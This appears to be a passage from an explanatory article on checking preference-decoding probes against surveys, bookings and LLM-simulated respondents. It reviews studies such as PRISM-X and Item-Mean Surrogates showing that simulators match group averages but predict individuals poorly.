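| Comfort and flexibility, both from the survey | 0.25 |
| Comfort and flexibility, both from the probe | 0.65 |

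The probe's comfort reading agrees moderately well with the survey and the bookings. But it agrees more closely with the probe's flexibility reading, which would not have shown up in a study that decoded only comfort. The survey gives little reason to think that the two wishes usually go together, so the probe may be detecting something that raises both readings, such as signs of wealth or a polite style.

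Three measures also make it possible to estimate how well the probe tracks whatever they have in common. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the probe and this shared want is

√(0.45 × 0.40 / 0.50) = 0.60

This is higher than the probe's correlation with either the survey or the bookings, because both contain errors. The same calculation gives 0.75 for the survey and 0.67 for the bookings. On the traditional view, the shared want is the person's preference. If people have several wants, the shared want is only the part on which the three measures agree, and the rest of what they want may be just as real.

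The estimate fails if two measures share an error. A probe trained on the survey answers would learn any exaggeration they contain, which would raise its agreement with the survey and make it look more accurate. Researchers would do better to train the probe on one kind of label and compare it with two others. PRISM includes participants' survey ratings, their choices between replies and their conversations, but the survey ratings correlated only weakly with what people said had influenced their choices. Unless better questions strengthen that correlation, the data may contain little shared preference for a probe to find.

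## Simulated respondents in place of real people

Asking people what they want is slow and expensive, especially if they are asked twice. Simulated respondents are much cheaper. Researchers give a language model a real person's profile, have it answer as that person, and use the answer as the label for a probe. But the simulated answers have to be accurate for individuals. A simulator that only reproduces how travellers usually answer can't show whether a probe has decoded a particular traveller's desire correctly.

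### The same people, two years later

*PRISM-X*, from May 2026, compares simulated respondents with the people they stand for. The researchers brought back 530 participants from PRISM about two years after the original survey and conversations. Each participant compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was Llama-3.1-8B as released. The researchers trained the second on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third also had ten learned vectors for each participant, meant to capture that person's tastes. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

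Participants completed four rounds, covering three kinds of subject from the original study and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent the same opening message to all four chatbots, picked the best reply and then continued all four conversations. Afterwards they ranked the chatbots, rated each from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for it per week, up to $10, though nobody paid.

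Training on preferences raised the chatbots' ratings, but tuning to the individual added little. Participants rated the personally tuned chatbot 5.8 points above the released model and the pooled one 4.3 points above. They offered only 10 cents more per week for the personal version. They rated the chatbot with a description in its prompt lowest, 3.6 points below the released model.

Personal tuning may have helped only a little for several reasons. People may want largely the same things from a chatbot, which would leave little individual preference for a probe to find in such data. Or the pooled model may already adapt to people through their messages, because those who ask about a subject in a similar way also like similar answers. A probe could then find the preference in the message without any record of the person. The researchers suggest both explanations. PRISM also contains only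 about 46 ratings per participant, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes. A change in tastes seems a less likely explanation, since 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI model in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

Even the small gain may not come from the participant's own ratings. None of the four chatbots was tuned to a different person, so the study can't rule this out. Wang and colleagues included that control with their simulated users.

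### GPT-4o in the participants' place

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, description of their values and instructions for an AI model. In the easier condition, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four chatbots. In the harder condition, it held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them.

| Ranking compared with the participant's | Same favourite | Kendall's τ |
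|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Kendall's τ is the share of chatbot pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.22 means the rankings agree on about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The last row shows how well participants agreed with themselves on two measures taken in the same session. They might have agreed less if the researchers had asked again weeks later.

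A simple program provides a stricter comparison than guessing. Relative to the released model, participants were 1.7 times as likely to rank the personally tuned chatbot first, 1.6 times as likely for the pooled one and 0.8 times as likely for the prompted one. The personally tuned chatbot was therefore the favourite in about

1.7 / (1 + 1.7 + 1.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.33

of cases. A program that always named it would do as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. That condition is a harsh test, because even a perfect copy of a person might prefer a different chatbot after a different conversation. The 40.1% is fairer to GPT-4o, since it judged exactly what the participant had judged.

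GPT-4o was much better at predicting which chatbots were popular overall. The popularity scores from its rankings correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 with those from people, although it reversed the top two chatbots in the easier condition. This may require little knowledge of people, because people and GPT-4o both favoured longer replies. Opening replies averaged about 355 characters for the two chatbots trained on preferences, 306 for the released model and 262 for the prompted one, so ranking the chatbots by reply length would have given nearly the same order.

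A chatbot's position affected GPT-4o's rankings much more than people's. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first chatbot in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. People ranked the chatbot in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers had randomised the order, so the bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, and a study that reported only overall popularity would have missed it. But it still added errors to the individual judgements.

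Simulated users often chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or recent news. An automated grader scored how natural the messages were from 1 to 10, and gave real participants 7.3 and simulated users 2.3. Simulated users also repeated details of their profiles far more often. The differences in naturalness and repetition could mislead someone testing a probe, because typos and casual punctuation can change its readings, and a user who recites her profile is easier to classify.

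The differences also affected the chatbots' replies. When real users became more flattering, the chatbot's next reply tended to be more flattering too, whereas it tended to be less flattering when simulated users did the same. A probe that reads activations late in a simulated conversation may therefore be measuring different chatbot behaviour than it would in a conversation with a real person.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers describe their method as common but fairly simple, so their results don't set a limit on what better simulators can do.

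### Right on average and wrong about each person

Suppose four travellers rate the importance of legroom from 0 to 100, and a simulator predicts their ratings.

| Traveller | Own rating | Simulated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 70 |
| Ben | 70 | 10 |
| Carla | 30 | 90 |
| David | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The simulator has produced the right four numbers and assigned them to the wrong people. It matches the average and the whole distribution exactly. To find the correlation, subtract 50 from every rating, multiply each traveller's two results and add up the products:

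(40 × 20) + (20 × −40) + (−20 × 40) + (−40 × −20) = 0

The correlation is therefore zero, so the simulated ratings don't help identify who wants legroom. They are off by 40 points on average. Predicting 50 for everyone would be off by only 30, though it wouldn't help identify who wants legroom either.

Pooling answers to several questions can hide a simulator's failure to capture differences between people. If nearly everyone rates safety around 95 and the in-flight magazine around 5, a simulator that gives those two numbers for every traveller will correlate almost perfectly with the pooled answers.

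*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) looked for this problem in four public datasets. It compared published simulations with a baseline that predicts each person's answer to a question from the average of everyone else's answers. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, the simulations had looked good because they reached 89% of people's retest accuracy, but the baseline reached 92.6%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the baseline works only if other people have already answered the question.

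### Why a longer profile helps so little

Ahn and colleagues then divided each answer into four parts:

answer = question's average + person's general tendency + person's view on this question + noise

The traveller may have a general tendency to rate everything a little high, and a specific view about legroom that makes her rate it higher still because of her back. The researchers could use the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 to separate both the tendency and the specific view from noise.

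| Source of variation around a question's average | Share |
|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% |
| View on the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

A perfect simulator could explain the first two parts, or 61.2% of the variation. The published simulations explained 5.3%. In the other datasets, which lack repeated answers, they explained between 1.8% and 10.8%. The simulations did contain some information about individuals. In the Megastudy, a collection of studies, they explained 4.44% of the variation, but at most 0.04% when Ahn and colleagues matched each participant with predictions made for someone else.

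In the same collection, the model explained 0.10% of the variation with no profile, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with a full record of earlier survey answers. A profile describes someone in general, but most of the stable variation is specific to particular questions, so a profile helps only when it contains something relevant. In Twin-2K-500, the model's predictions of people's views on particular questions explained 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other subjects.

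Missing information may be only part of the explanation. A ridge regression using the same kind of records in Twin-2K-500 explained 15.4% of the variation, about three times as much as the language model. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, but its score still shows that the records contained information the language model didn't use.

Training a simulator on human answers can also make the spread of its answers more realistic while making them match the actual people less well. In the Megastudy, this kind of training increased the spread of the simulated answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variation explained by people's views on particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

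### When simulations of individuals succeed

Simulators given a lot of relevant information have produced more favourable results. The best-known project began in 2024, when researchers interviewed about 1,000 Americans and simulated their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. They reported that the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The latest version of their paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds several comparisons.

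| Prediction of survey answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude, demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would reach 75% of retest accuracy (59.3 / 79.5), so the original figure of 85% was less impressive than it sounds. The new results are better evidence. With both the interview and the survey answers, Claude got about two-thirds of the way from the most common answer to retest accuracy:

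(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

With demographics alone, it got only 5% of the way. Park and colleagues had also removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or other survey questions, so Claude couldn't simply look up the answers.

The interviews didn't help Claude predict participants' choices in five economic games played for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. Claude's average error was 0.27 when given demographics and 0.29 when given the interview and survey, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Because these choices had consequences, they are closer to revealed preferences than survey answers are.

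Kinzinger and Hartmann also report a good result for individuals. They simulated 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested the simulations on 183 questions. In the best of 60 settings, the simulated answers had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the real ones. They compared people within each question, so predicting only the average answers couldn't raise this score. In the Megastudy, a similar measure was about 0.20.

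Differences in subject matter probably explain part of this gap. The panel contains more than 900 answers per person from a single year, on subjects such as work, family and household equipment, and many of these answers are likely to help predict others. A life story also contains a lot of information about someone's religion or politics. Simulating a traveller's choice of seat might work if the profile included her complaints about her back and her last 20 bookings, but her age and job would be much less informative.

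Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel's answers from before 2023 to predict later answers from the same people. For the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers with no information about the person, 51% with background facts and 53% with a profile and relevant earlier answers. The distribution of predicted answers across the group improved more, as its distance from the human distribution fell from 0.53 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means identical.

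The simulated distributions matched the human ones most closely on questions about family, politics and religion, and less closely on leisure and personality. Individual predictions were best for yes-or-no questions, for questions most people agreed on, and for people who tended to give common answers. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend simulations mainly for estimating how a group will answer and for testing questionnaires.

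Some of these conditions make success easy, because a simulator that always gives the most common answer will usually be right under them, even though it doesn't tell people apart. A probe for desires most needs checking on people who don't fit a stereotype, such as a business traveller who asks for the cheapest flight but prefers comfort. Simulators also tend to predict these people badly.

### When groups are wrong too

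Even predictions about groups can fail. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 language models answer a 68-question survey as real Lithuanian employees, based on 11 facts about each person, such as age, role and length of service. They scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the statistical properties of the human data. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the real answers of the same 100 employees.

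A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers with realistic distributions and correlations, scored 0.82. The researchers had fitted it to data from the other 163 employees, and its artificial respondents didn't correspond to real people. Like the shuffled legroom ratings, it did well on group statistics without containing any information about individuals.

The simulated data also contained relationships that the human data did not. The researchers tested seven chains in which one attitude might affect another through a third. None of the effects was significant among the employees, but four were significant in the pooled simulated data. Someone using the simulations to study why people want things could easily mistake such a pattern for a finding about real people.

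*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's choices of visual designs, such as app screens and page layouts, with those of 2,073 participants in 29 commercial studies. The model received the same images as the participants and a description of the audience. Its most popular design was also the participants' favourite in 53% of the 78 tasks. Guessing between two designs would match the favourite 50% of the time. The model's distribution of choices differed significantly from the participants' in 44% of tasks.

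The newer GPT-5.2 picked the participants' favourite in 65% of tasks, 12 points more than the older model. Kuric and colleagues conclude that changing the model made no significant difference, but 78 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement. The standard error of the difference would be about 8 points if the two runs were independent samples. The researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, the company whose research platform supplied the studies. They compared the choices of whole audiences, so their results don't show how often a simulator would be right about one person.

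### A probe and a simulator with the same stereotype

Checking a probe against a simulator has a further problem, because the probe reads a language model and the simulator is one too. If both models associate students with wanting low fares, the probe and the simulator will give matching results for students whether or not those students want low fares.

Suppose 100 students ask for the cheapest flight. Sixty put price first, and 40 put comfort first because their parents are paying. The simulator receives each student's age and occupation and returns "price" for all of them. One probe also returns "price" for everyone. A second probe responds to remarks about parents in the messages and correctly labels all 60 students who put price first and 30 of the other 40.

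| Probe | Agreement with the simulator | Agreement with the students |
|---|---|---|
| Returns "price" for every student | 100% | 60% |
| Responds to remarks about parents | 70% | 90% |

Researchers who relied on the simulator would pick the worse probe and have no sign that anything was wrong, because agreement looks the same whether it reflects the truth or a shared mistake.

Using a different company's model as the simulator is only a partial remedy. In the Lithuanian study, simulated samples from different models resembled one another about as much as the typical model's sample resembled the human data, with scores of 0.73 and 0.71 respectively, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they use different reference samples. Averaging the answers of all the models gave a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, which suggests that their errors aren't independent.

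The shared assumptions can even be accurate for groups. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed a profile from an ordinary employee to a manager, or the reverse, the answers moved in the same direction as the real difference between the two groups in 99.6% of comparisons. The average size of the change was also about right. A probe and a simulator that both relied on this difference would give the same wrong answer about a disengaged manager.

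A richer profile reduces the problem if it contains facts that contradict the stereotype. Researchers could also give the simulator an interview transcript that the probed model never receives. They would still need answers from some real people to check whether the simulator uses that information correctly. The most useful comparison would be among people with the same age, job and income, because demographic stereotypes can't explain differences in what they want. If a simulator could predict which of the 100 students wanted comfort, its agreement with a probe would be stronger evidence that the probe is right, at least for similar people and questions.

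### What simulators are still useful for

Simulated respondents work well for testing software before a study begins, because these tests don't require them to resemble real people. Researchers can generate 500 users with several conversations each, assign their labels by coin toss and run the full analysis to look for leaks between the training and test sets. They can also check that the program handles missing answers and that reversing the order of two replies doesn't change the result.

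Simulations can help with pilot studies too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that most models reproduced the direction of the main effects in their data, which may be enough to choose between two versions of a questionnaire. They advise against using language models to calculate how many participants a study needs, because the simulated answers vary too little. On questions about work performance, the standard deviation of the typical model's answers was 0.55 times that of human answers. The sample needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, and 0.55² is about 0.30, so researchers who relied on such a simulation might recruit 300 people for a study that needed 1,000. A copula fitted to existing human answers is cheaper and more accurate for this purpose.

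Finally, researchers can use simulated people to test for failures they already suspect. For example, a model could play a traveller who prefers comfort but must request the cheapest fare because of her employer's rule, which she mentions once. If a probe meant to decode her unconstrained preference returns "price", it has failed, whether or not such a traveller exists. Even a probe that passes this one test by returning "comfort" may be wrong about real travellers, who often won't mention the rule.
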